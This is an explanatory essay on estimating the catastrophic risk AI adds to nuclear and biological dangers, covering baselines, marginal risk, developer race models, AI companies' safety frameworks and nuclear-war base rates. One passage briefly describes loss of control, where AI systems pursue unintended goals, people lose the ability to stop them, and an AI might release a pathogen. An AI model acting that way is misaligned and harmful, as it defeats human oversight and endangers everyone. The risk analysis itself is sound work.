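# How much catastrophic risk AI adds to existing nuclear and biological risks

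## What it means for AI to add to a risk that already exists

The catastrophic risk that AI adds is the difference between the chance of catastrophe with AI and the chance without it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed specialists about the risk from large language models (LLMs). Their median estimates for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people were 0.3% without capable AI and 1.5% with it. By those estimates, AI adds 1.2 percentage points a year and multiplies the risk by five. The other 0.3 points would exist without AI. Some risk of nuclear war would also exist without AI, because the weapons already exist and would remain if all AI research stopped.

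In general terms,

added risk = P(catastrophe with AI) − P(catastrophe in the comparison world).

The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe in a comparison world with no AI, or with less of it. Added risk is the probability with AI minus the baseline. It is measured in percentage points and can be negative. The risk ratio is the probability with AI divided by the baseline. Anyone who knows the baseline can convert one measure to the other, because added risk equals the baseline × (the risk ratio − 1). In the epidemic case, the baseline is 0.3% and the ratio is 5, so the added risk is 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 1.2 percentage points.

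Both measures are standard in medicine, where researchers have learned to specify what they are comparing. According to the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), "the causal effect of aspirin" means nothing until someone names the alternatives, for example 150 mg a day for five years against no aspirin. "The effect of AI" is at least as vague. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* shows that the specialists' 0.3% was a plain forecast for 2028, so it already included whatever AI progress they expected. For the 1.5%, they assumed that language models had reached certain abilities in biology. Strictly, then, the gap between the two figures compares a world where models have those abilities with the future the specialists expected, not with a world without AI.

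### Ratios and differences

A risk can increase by a large ratio even when the added risk is negligible. In an example from *Causal Inference*, 3 people in a million fall ill with a treatment and 1 in a million without it, so the ratio is 3 but the difference is only 2 in a million. Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of a second danger from 1% to 1.1%. The ratio is only 1.1, but the added risk is 1,000 in a million, which is 500 times larger than in the first example. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the second danger deserves attention first.

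*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* recommends that medical researchers report both the ratio and the difference between two risks, because a ratio alone can make an effect on a rare outcome look bigger than it is. One of its model trials compared two stomach drugs in hospital patients. The ratio of death rates was 1.05, which seems small, but the difference was 0.93 percentage points, or nearly one extra death per hundred patients (though the range of uncertainty just reached zero).

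The ratio has the advantage that, in medicine, it tends to change less than the difference when a finding is applied to a population with another baseline. If that were also true of catastrophes, a fivefold increase would apply whether the baseline was 0.3% or 0.03%, and the added risk would be 1.2 points in one case and 0.12 in the other. Two people could then agree on AI's effect and still differ tenfold on the risk it adds, because they disagree about the baseline. It is hard to know whether ratios carry over this way, since catastrophes are too rare to test it.

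### Hazard rates

A probability of catastrophe also needs a period. The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate stays constant, the probability over a longer period is

P = 1 − exp(−hazard rate × years).

In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which the formula converts to a probability of about 11%. The probability is below 12% because a catastrophe in March rules out a first catastrophe in April. This gap hardly matters at low risks, but it does at high ones. A 75% probability corresponds to an accumulated hazard of about 1.39, which can't itself be a probability because it is greater than 1.

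For the epidemic case, if both rates stayed constant (a strong assumption over a century), the formula gives these results:

| Period | Without capable AI | With capable AI | Added risk | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.2 points | 5.0 |
| 10 years | 3% | 14% | 11 points | 4.7 |
| 25 years | 7% | 31% | 24 points | 4.3 |
| 100 years | 26% | 78% | 52 points | 3.0 |

The ratio of the probability of catastrophe with AI to the probability without it falls as the period grows, even though AI has the same effect every year. Over a long enough period, both probabilities approach 100% and the ratio approaches 1. So a claim that AI "triples the risk" over a given period can be consistent with a fivefold increase in the yearly rate.

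The formula can also be inverted to give the hazard rate, which is −ln(1 − P) divided by the number of years. Health economists routinely convert in both directions. For example, the plan for a Belgian study of delayed cancer care, *Evaluating the health and health economic impact of the COVID-19 pandemic*, includes both equations.

Yearly rates are especially useful for comparing forecasts that end at different dates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains forecasts that put the chance of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of the population at 0.25% by the end of 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. The second figure is six times the first, mostly because it covers twenty more years. The forecasts imply a yearly chance of about 0.04% up to 2030 and 0.06% between 2030 and 2050.

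Those forecasts came from superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy. That record is largely on short-range questions, as Williams points out in an account of a 2022 forecasting tournament, and nobody yet knows whether they can forecast accurately as far ahead as 2050.

### Catastrophe thresholds

The catastrophe threshold is how large an event must be to count as a catastrophe, and it varies widely between sources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a California law on advanced AI that sets it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The survey behind the opening example used 100,000 deaths. In the tournament that Williams describes, a catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. The organisers asked separately about extinction,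 which they defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

Any event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills at least 100,000 people, so the larger event can't be more likely than the smaller one. The risk at the higher threshold is the risk at the lower one multiplied by a conditional probability, the chance that an event passing the lower threshold also passes the higher one. If there is a 2% chance that a pathogen kills at least 1% of humanity, and one in ten such pathogens would kill at least 10%, the chance of killing at least 10% is 0.2%. In practice, the conditional probability is often a guess, and AI may change it. If AI helped many unskilled people attempt small attacks, it would raise the risk at a low threshold far more than at a high one, so a risk ratio estimated for 100,000 deaths would be wrong for extinction.

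Two surveys can produce the same probability for differently defined events. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 and got a median of 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the earlier survey. But they counted any outbreak that caused at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. An outbreak that killed 20,000 people and caused a trillion dollars of damage would count in their survey but not in the earlier one. Their forecasters' median for an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths could therefore be no higher than 0.3%.

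The problem is worse for estimates from unrelated authors. Williams lists six estimates of the most extreme biological risk, ranging from 0.01% to 3.3%. The highest is the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2120, while the forecasting site Metaculus gives 0.17% for the death of more than 95% of people by 2100. Some of the spread comes from disagreement and some from differing definitions, but the list alone doesn't show how much comes from each. Two of the estimates are for the same outcome, human extinction by 2100. A group of seven biorisk experts gave 1.01% and the superforecasters gave 0.012%, a more than eightyfold difference that reflects real disagreement.

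Expected harm, the average damage per year, differs from the chance of a catastrophe because it also includes damage too small to count as one. In Anterola and colleagues' model of cyberattacks, most of the harm that AI adds comes from many small crimes, none of them close to a catastrophe. AI could double this kind of expected harm without changing the chance of a catastrophe.

### Three ways AI can change the total

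AI can make an existing danger more likely or more deadly. Anterola and colleagues split the harm from each path between a cause and a disaster into the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm a successful attempt does. AI might raise any of these. If a catastrophe is defined by a threshold of 100,000 deaths, and AI raises an outbreak's death toll from 60,000 to 120,000, then AI has added a catastrophe even though the number of outbreaks is the same.

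AI can also create new dangers. The main example is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend and people permanently lose the ability to stop them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that this danger has no baseline. Its probability in a world without AI is zero, so all of it is added risk, and calculating a risk ratio would mean dividing by zero. Loss of control can overlap with older dangers, though. Williams mentions that an AI might itself release a pathogen. An analyst who entered that event under both loss of control and epidemics would count it twice.

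Finally, AI can lower an existing risk. Many forecasters in the 2022 tournament thought that technology would make it easier to create dangerous pathogens, and most also expected it to bring more ways of fighting disease, such as faster vaccines. AI could speed up both. An estimate that counts only what attackers gain is a gross figure, and subtracting what defenders gain gives the net figure. For example, Anterola and colleagues exclude defence from their main estimate for cyberattacks, which is $67.9 billion of added harm a year on assumptions they call illustrative. If AI-assisted defence cancels three quarters of the harm from the most common attacks, their estimate drops to about $30.7 billion.

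These effects can offset one another. Suppose the baseline risk from all routes together is 1% a year. AI adds 0.4 percentage points to old dangers and 0.2 through a new one, and better defences take away 0.5. The total becomes 1.1%, so the added risk is only 0.1 points, but the attributable share, the fraction of the total risk that AI is a cause of, is more than half. *Causal Inference* gives a similar example on a smaller scale. In an invented family of twenty, ten would die if everyone had a heart transplant and ten would die if nobody did. The average effect is zero, even though the operation changes the outcome for twelve people, killing six who would have lived and saving six who would have died.

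### The order of work

There is little historical data on catastrophes and none on future AI systems, so many of the inputs to a risk estimate have to come from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability estimates from specialists. In the version Murray and colleagues use, experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and analysts pool the revised figures.

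An estimate of added risk proceeds in this order:

1. Choose the comparison world, and fix the threshold and the period along with it.
2. Estimate the baseline risk in that world. Murray and colleagues rely on historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports for this step, and they finish it before they bring AI in.
3. Work out how AI changes each route, including any route that it opens or makes safer. The evidence may be an AI system's score on a set of test tasks, or a trial that compares people who have AI with people who do not. Experts then have to judge what such results imply for events outside the laboratory.
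4. Combine the routes without counting any event twice. Murray and colleagues enter a range for each quantity and run the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges, so that the uncertainty carries through to the total.
5. Check the result. Murray and colleagues once planted three false figures among the twelve baseline probabilities that they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This was a single reviewer in a field with plenty of recorded attacks. A reviewer of catastrophe estimates has far less to go on.

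## Choosing the world to compare with

The choice of comparison world can change an estimate of added risk more than any figure in it. Suppose AI is improving fast and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1.5%. The table compares that world with five others, using invented figures.

| Comparison world | Chance of catastrophe there | Added risk | Risk ratio | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
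| No AI at all | 0.3% | 1.2 points | 5.0 | Whether AI as a whole is worth its dangers |
| AI frozen at today's level | 0.6% | 0.9 points | 2.5 | Whether to halt development |
| Slow progress | 1.0% | 0.5 points | 1.5 | Whether to slow development down |
| Attackers have only the internet and existing tools | 0.2% | 1.3 points | 7.5 | Whether models need safeguards against misuse |
| One model missing, all others present | 1.45% | 0.05 points | 1.03 | Whether one developer should release that model |

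One analyst could report an added risk of 1.3 points and another 0.05 points without disagreeing about a single fact.

### Five worlds and the decisions they serve

A world with no AI at all is the right comparison for judging AI as a whole, but it is also the hardest to describe. Ordinary software has contained some form of AI for decades, so an analyst has to pick a date when the imagined world starts to differ from the real one. The baseline is very uncertain even for a danger with plenty of data. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues assume $500 billion of damage a year without AI, based on an estimate with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. The $500 billion estimate also dates from early 2026, when criminals were already using AI, so it may not quite represent a world without it.

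Nobody can choose a world without AI now, because too many people already have copies of capable models. A halt to development could at best freeze AI at today's level, so anyone deciding on a halt should compare continued development with that frozen world. The risk there could still grow. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one test of a model as a lower bound on its abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use it. An analyst who assumed that yearly risk would stay at today's level after a halt might therefore set the baseline too low and attribute too much risk to further progress. Better defences, however, would reduce the risk in the frozen world.

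The choice may also be between faster and slower AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a halt infeasible and undesirable but wants developers to slow down. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Judging this proposal requires comparing the risk under fast and slow progress, as some 2026 forecasts do. The total risk from AI is the wrong figure because part of it would remain at the slower speed. The comparison also depends on the date. If slow progress leads to the same dangerous abilities five years later, comparing the two worlds in 2030 isn't the same as comparing them when each reaches those abilities.

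In trials of AI assistance, the control group usually has only the internet and existing tools. This comparison takes AI away from the attacker but not from anyone else, including the people who detect outbreaks and make vaccines. The table therefore gives it a lower baseline than the world with no AI, where defenders lose AI too. The comparison suits decisions about safeguards, because a safeguard can prevent little if the model gives a novice nothing beyond what a search engine would. But "only the internet" needs a definition now that search results include AI-generated answers.

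A developer deciding whether to release a model usually controls only that model. If an attacker could get the same help from a rival's model, withholding this one changes little. The relevant figure is then the marginal risk, which is the risk that one model or developer adds given what else is already available.

### Marginal risk and open models

Much of the early work on marginal risk concerned open models. The developer of an open model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can adapt such a model freely, but the developer can hardly monitor what they do with it and can't take it back. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to estimate how much risk this adds. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which might go as follows for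 fraudulent email:

1. Specify the threat model, meaning who would do the harm and how. Here, criminals use an open model to write messages that trick people into giving up their passwords.
2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Criminals already send such messages, which they write themselves or with closed models.
3. Examine the existing defences. Email filters and browser warnings stop many scams, however well somebody has written them.
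4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. It isn't enough that the model can write a convincing message. The question is whether criminals who have it deceive more people than they otherwise would.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the extra risk. Filters might adapt within weeks, or not at all.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example that criminals' numbers stay the same.

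Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in early 2024 was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models for dangers including cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that some disagreements arose because authors had covered different steps of the risk assessment and made different assumptions. For example, one author might show that a model could provide dangerous information, and another that the information was already in a library. Both could be right without either having estimated the marginal risk. Because the finding is about earlier evidence, it can't show that the marginal risk of a 2026 model is low.

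The method doesn't specify what to compare a model's release with. In a related policy brief, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues suggested comparing open models with either closed models or older technologies, and the two comparisons can give very different results. Anterola and colleagues use a multiplier that depends on how a developer releases a model. It equals 1 for public access through the developer's own service and can exceed 1 for open weights. Suppose the multiplier for open weights is 1.5 and a closed release would add 0.2 percentage points of risk. An open release would then add 0.3 points compared with no release, but 0.1 compared with a closed release. The larger figure matters for deciding whether to release the model at all, and the smaller one for deciding whether to publish its weights.

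### How AI companies word the comparison

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about it. The table shows some of the comparisons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

| Company | Danger | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping novices create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
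| OpenAI | Speeding up AI research | OpenAI's own researchers in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic | Speeding up AI research | The pace of progress before AI contributed much to it |
| Google DeepMind, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues | Helping with high-impact cyberattacks | A world "without generative AI" |

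The choice of year matters because ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, while the best models of 2023 included GPT-4. Any help GPT-4 could give a weapons programme is therefore part of the baseline under Anthropic's wording, but part of AI's contribution under OpenAI's.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research compares the present pace of progress with the past pace. Anthropic would consider it crossed if progress doubled in speed and AI's own work were a plausible reason. In July 2026 it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI's help only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its former pace. AI would then have doubled the pace relative to a world without its help, but progress would be no faster than before, and Anthropic wants to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. That is a reasonable purpose for a warning threshold, but an estimate of the risk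 AI adds needs a comparison with the world as it would have been without AI.

Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks don't include a world to compare with. The thresholds describe only what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. But OpenAI does make a comparison earlier, when it decides which dangers to track closely. One requirement is that the harm be "net new", meaning the attacker could not have caused it, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021. OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed its criteria.

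When OpenAI decides how much protection a dangerous model needs, its advisers weigh the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

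That last condition is easy to meet. If the rival's safeguards stopped 60% of attempts at misuse, OpenAI could meet it by stopping 61%, even if it had stopped 95% before. Any stricter limit would have to come from the condition about overall risk, which depends heavily on what OpenAI counts as meaningful. The wording may change soon, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, still applied the existing thresholds.

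Anthropic moved towards comparing its risks with those of competitors in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did, although *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also allows what it calls marginal risk analysis, in which Anthropic argues that its systems add relatively little risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But rivals' risks are unavoidable only if nobody can persuade or compel the rivals to change.

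Anthropic attaches its own conditions to this argument. If it relies partly on the argument when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish how its models and protections compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal risk is small.

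### Objections to marginal risk

*marginal risk is bs*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, attacks the idea of marginal risk as an excuse for recklessness. It describes a hypothetical laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If the staff learned that another laboratory was just as careless, nobody would think this made their own conduct acceptable.

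The moral point is sound, but the example is a weak objection to marginal risk as a measure. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic in a given month is 1.99%. Closing either laboratory would lower that by 0.99 points, so each has almost the same marginal risk as it would have alone. Marginal risk becomes small only when others would probably cause the same disaster anyway. The objection applies to those cases, where a low marginal risk is little guide to whether the conduct is acceptable.

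The author also thinks that marginal reasoning discourages cooperation. Each developer takes the others' behaviour as given, finds its own contribution small and carries on, when they should all be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks. Anthropic starts from the same problem but argues that a careful developer that paused alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace and lose its own ability to do safety research. It therefore makes some promises conditional. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will match their protection or delay until it can.

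Conditional promises help only if developers can check each other's conduct, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to do so. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the new policy by the research organisation GovAI, raises the worry that other companies will use the policy as an excuse to weaken their commitments. GovAI still prefers that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it won't keep. A developer can also reason about marginal risk and still act before others do. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

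Another objection in the post, which is harder to answer, is that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each release without slowing down, by releasing smaller improvements more often. If ten companies do this and each adds one percentage point of risk in a month, the total rises by ten points, though each company can describe its own contribution as small.

Comparing a new model with a world that already contains earlier models hides the risk they add together. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.3%, and each new model multiplies it by 1.1. If developers compare each model only with those already available, the risk ratio is always 1.1 and no release looks alarming. But each release raises the baseline for the next, and after 17 releases the yearly risk is about 1.5%, five times where it began.

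Fixed baselines such as 2021 or 2023 are worth keeping because they prevent the drift. But as the years pass, it gets harder to know what people could do with the tools of 2021, and a comparison with 2021 can't show which of the 17 models did the most harm. An analyst can report both the increase in risk since the fixed date and the increase from the latest model.

A stated limit on total risk would also help, because outsiders could see when a company relaxed it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies and found that several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken together. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a limit on total risk.

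### Three developers and one disaster

The post initially argued that with three to ten leading AI developers, the marginal risk from one developer should be between a third and a tenth of the total. A commenter showed that it can be much smaller.

In the commenter's example, each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. All three are equally likely to get there first, and the first system decides the outcome. There is a 10% chance that it is safe, in which case it prevents later dangerous ones. Otherwise disaster follows. For n developers,

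P(disaster) = (1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9,

where 1 − 0.2ⁿ is the chance that at least one developer succeeds and 0.9 is the chance that the first system is unsafe.

| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of disaster | Increase from adding the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

If any one of the three developers quits, the chance of disaster falls from 89.28% to 86.4%. Each developer therefore has a marginal risk of 2.88 points, and the three marginal risks sum to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. No developer's marginal risk includes the other 80.64 points, because if one developer quits, another will usually cause the disaster instead. With ten such developers, the chance of disaster would be almost exactly 90%, and each developer's marginal risk would be less than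 a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

A method named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley divides the total among the developers by assuming they arrive one at a time in random order. A developer adds 72 points if it arrives first, 14.4 if second and 2.88 if third. Each place is equally likely, so its average contribution is (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) / 3 = 29.76 points. The three developers' shares add up to the total of 89.28 points.

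The risk would fall by 2.88 points if one developer quit and the others carried on, and by 89.28 points if a government stopped all three. The Shapley share of 29.76 points is useful for dividing responsibility, for example when splitting the cost of a joint safety programme. It doesn't predict the effect of any decision, because no developer acting alone could lower the risk by that much.

How much a developer lowers the risk by quitting depends on how many others have already quit. Once one has left, the next to leave lowers the risk by 14.4 points, and the last lowers it by 72. The post compares such a situation to a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating, but cooperating is only worthwhile if the others do too. With a risk this large, even a selfish developer might prefer that nobody built the system, but it would need confidence that the others would stop too. In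 a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, assurances alone would not be enough, because each developer would gain by carrying on whatever the others did.

The figures differ this much because the probabilities are large. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the system instead of 80%, the total risk would be 2.67% and the three marginal risks would sum to 2.65 points, so the choice of method would hardly matter. Correlation can widen the gaps further. If the developers used such similar technology that all three would succeed or all three would fail, an 80% chance of success would mean a 72% chance of disaster whether there were one developer or three, so each developer's marginal risk would be zero.

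The example also assumes that a new developer doesn't change how the others behave. The post suggests that it might, because more competition can encourage risk-taking. If the third developer's arrival cut each developer's chance of building a safe system from 10% to 5%, the chance of disaster would be 94.24%, and the newcomer would add 7.84 percentage points of risk instead of 2.88.

A new developer could also lower the overall risk. Another commenter objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI in the way the post describes, and that people build it because they believe their own contribution makes a good future more likely. The author replied that the post was criticizing marginal risk as an official standard, whatever reasons individuals might have. But the commenter also compared a world with the developer to a world without it, and expected the marginal risk to be negative. Amodei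 gives this as the original case for Anthropic: by publishing safety techniques and attracting staff who care about them, the company could push its rivals to do better and leave the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist.

In the three-developer example, the third developer would have to raise every developer's chance of building a safe system from 10% to about 12.9% to offset the risk it adds. If it improved only its own system, its chance would have to be about 18.7%, which would be enough because it would sometimes build its system before a more dangerous rival did.

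These thresholds are low, but the example leaves out the pace of AI development. Amodei accepts that a leading company can pull others towards safer practice and also speed up the whole field, leaving everyone less time to make their systems safe. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but he runs the company, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without it.

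## Estimating nuclear and biological risk without AI

No nuclear war has killed 10 million people in the eighty or so years since the first atomic bombs. Dividing events by years gives a yearly rate of zero, which can't be right, because the weapons exist and governments plan for their use. Statisticians have several ways to estimate a more sensible rate from a record with no events.

### Rates for events that have never happened

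The oldest method is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has always risen so far. Laplace first assumed that every probability from 0 to 100% was equally likely, then updated that assumption using the record. After n years without an event, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2). After eighty years without one, the chance is 1/82, or about 1.2%.

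The statistician Harold Jeffreys started from a different assumption, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and near 100%. The chance is then 0.5/(n + 1), or about 0.6% when n is 80. Both assumptions are supposed to express ignorance, but they give different answers from the same data. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) calls this troubling. Its method needs no such starting assumption, but its answers mostly fall between the other two.

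An upper bound is a different kind of figure. It is the highest yearly rate that would still have had a 5% chance of producing eighty years without an event:

(1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3.7%.

Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same result. The bound rules out very high rates with reasonable confidence, but it isn't a best guess of the rate.

These methods use only the length of the record. They would also give a 1.2%, 0.6% and 3.7% yearly chance of an impact by an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, because none has struck in the past eighty years either. Geology shows that the true rate is far lower. Laplace likewise conceded that someone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident that it will rise tomorrow than the formula implies.

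The estimate also changes a great deal if the event might be practically impossible. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes a version of the rule that allows for this. If someone starts with a 50% chance that deterrence makes a large nuclear war practically impossible, and otherwise reasons like Laplace, the yearly estimate after eighty years without such a war is 1/82², or 0.015%. Even a 5% initial chance of impossibility lowers the estimate from the 1.2% given by Laplace's rule to 0.23%. Some experts come close to the view that such a war is impossible. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's argument that deterrence makes the probability nearly zero.

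The estimate depends on the year chosen to start the record. In the late 1940s there were probably too few atomic bombs to kill 10 million people, and starting the count in 1955 raises Laplace's figure to about 1.4%. The choice of death threshold matters more. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed more than 100,000 people, so with a threshold of 100,000 deaths the record contains one event. That event is a poor guide to the present, though, because only one side had nuclear weapons.

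### Near misses and survivorship

Eighty years without a nuclear war are less reassuring if the world came close to one several times. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear wars, including the Second World War, which did become one. They did not calculate a probability from the list because experts disagree about how close each incident came to nuclear war. For example, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American forces dropped depth charges on a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the commander ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch, but by others the submarine never came close to firing it.

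Spencer Graves describes a way to turn such incidents into a rate: choose a list of incidents, model the time between them, estimate the chance that a repeat of each would lead to war and how bad the war would be, and combine the results. In *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence*, Steward (2017) counts three crises in which nuclear war was a credible danger: the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan. Three crises in eighty years gives a rate of 3.75% a year for crises of this kind.

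The next step is to estimate the chance that such a crisis becomes a war. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) reports two estimates for the Cuban crisis from men who managed it. President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between one in three and one in two. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the risk at no more than 1 in 100. If all three crises were as dangerous as Kennedy thought Cuba was, the rate is between 1.3% and 1.9% a year. Using Bundy's figure, it is at most 0.04% a year. The engineer Martin Hellman's estimate, which covers only nuclear use arising from a crisis like Cuba, is between these, at 0.1% to 0.2% a year. All these figures would be lower for a war that killed 10 million people.

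A longer list of near misses doesn't by itself raise the estimate much. Suppose there were k incidents in eighty years and none led to war. The rule of succession, applied to incidents instead of years, gives each new incident a 1/(k + 2) chance of leading to war. Incidents happen k/80 times a year, so multiplying the two gives an annual chance of war of 0.75% for 3 incidents and 1.2% for 60, and it can never exceed 1.25%. Each extra incident is another opportunity for war, but also more evidence that incidents end peacefully. Only a judgment about how close the incidents came to war can change the estimate much, and experts disagree about that.

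More elaborate statistics haven't solved the problem. Steward describes an analysis by Robert Rauchhaus that concluded two countries without nuclear weapons were at least 893,000 times as likely to fight a war as two countries with them. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, who handled the lack of events more carefully, got a ratio between 0.09 and 30. Counting one small conflict, Kargil, as a war narrowed their range to between 0.08 and 3.

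Survivorship can also make the past look safer than it was, because nobody is left to record a catastrophe that kills everyone. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies this idea to asteroid impacts and defines a measure of the resulting overconfidence. Suppose a catastrophe had a 20% chance of happening in some past period, and observers had a 10% chance of surviving it. Only 2.4% of the possible histories that still contain observers would include the catastrophe. Observers who relied on their own history would underestimate the risk by a factor of about eight.

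This bias matters a great deal for extinction but much less for wars that most people survive. If a war kills 10 million people out of 8 billion, nearly everyone is left to record it. Even if the typical large war would have killed half of humanity, the bias could be at most twofold.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

The other way to get a baseline is to ask experts and forecasters. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Over 21 years, these figures correspond to about 0.24% and 0.05% per year.

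Both rates are far below Laplace's 1.2%, but the historical record can't show that they are too low:

| Yearly rate | Source | Chance of eighty years without such a war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Superforecasters | 96% |
| 0.24% | Experts | 82% |
| 0.6% | Jeffreys | 61% |
| 1.2% | Laplace | 37% |
| 3.7% | Upper bound | 5% |

Eighty peaceful years are only about 2.6 times as likely at the superforecasters' rate as at Laplace's, so the record alone shouldn't change the mind of someone with good reasons to favour either rate.

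The experts' estimates also varied widely around the medians. The middle half ranged from 1% to 18.5%, or from 0.05% to nearly 1% a year. Participants thought a catastrophe was most likely to start with a conflict between Russia and NATO, but they spread the risk fairly evenly across that conflict and others between China and the United States, on the Korean peninsula, between India and Pakistan, and between Israel and Iran.

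Williams and colleagues also asked experts how likely various events were before 2030 and how each would change the forecast for 2045. Multiplying an event's probability by its effect on the forecast gives the share of the total risk that lies in futures where the event happens. The table shows these shares, calculated from the experts' medians.

| Event before 2030 | Probability | Risk multiplied by | Share of total risk |
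|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 58% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 38% |
| Russia fights a NATO member other than the US | 10% | 3.0 | 30% |
| India and Pakistan fight | 20% | 1.4 | 28% |
| Russia and the US fight | 5% | 3.1 | 16% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because several of these events could happen in the same future. They are also rough, since different experts answered different questions. Still, an invasion of Taiwan accounts for more of the risk than a war between Russia and the United States, because the experts thought it five times as likely. These multipliers don't measure cause and effect, since an invasion might raise someone's forecast partly by showing how much risk China's leaders were willing to take.

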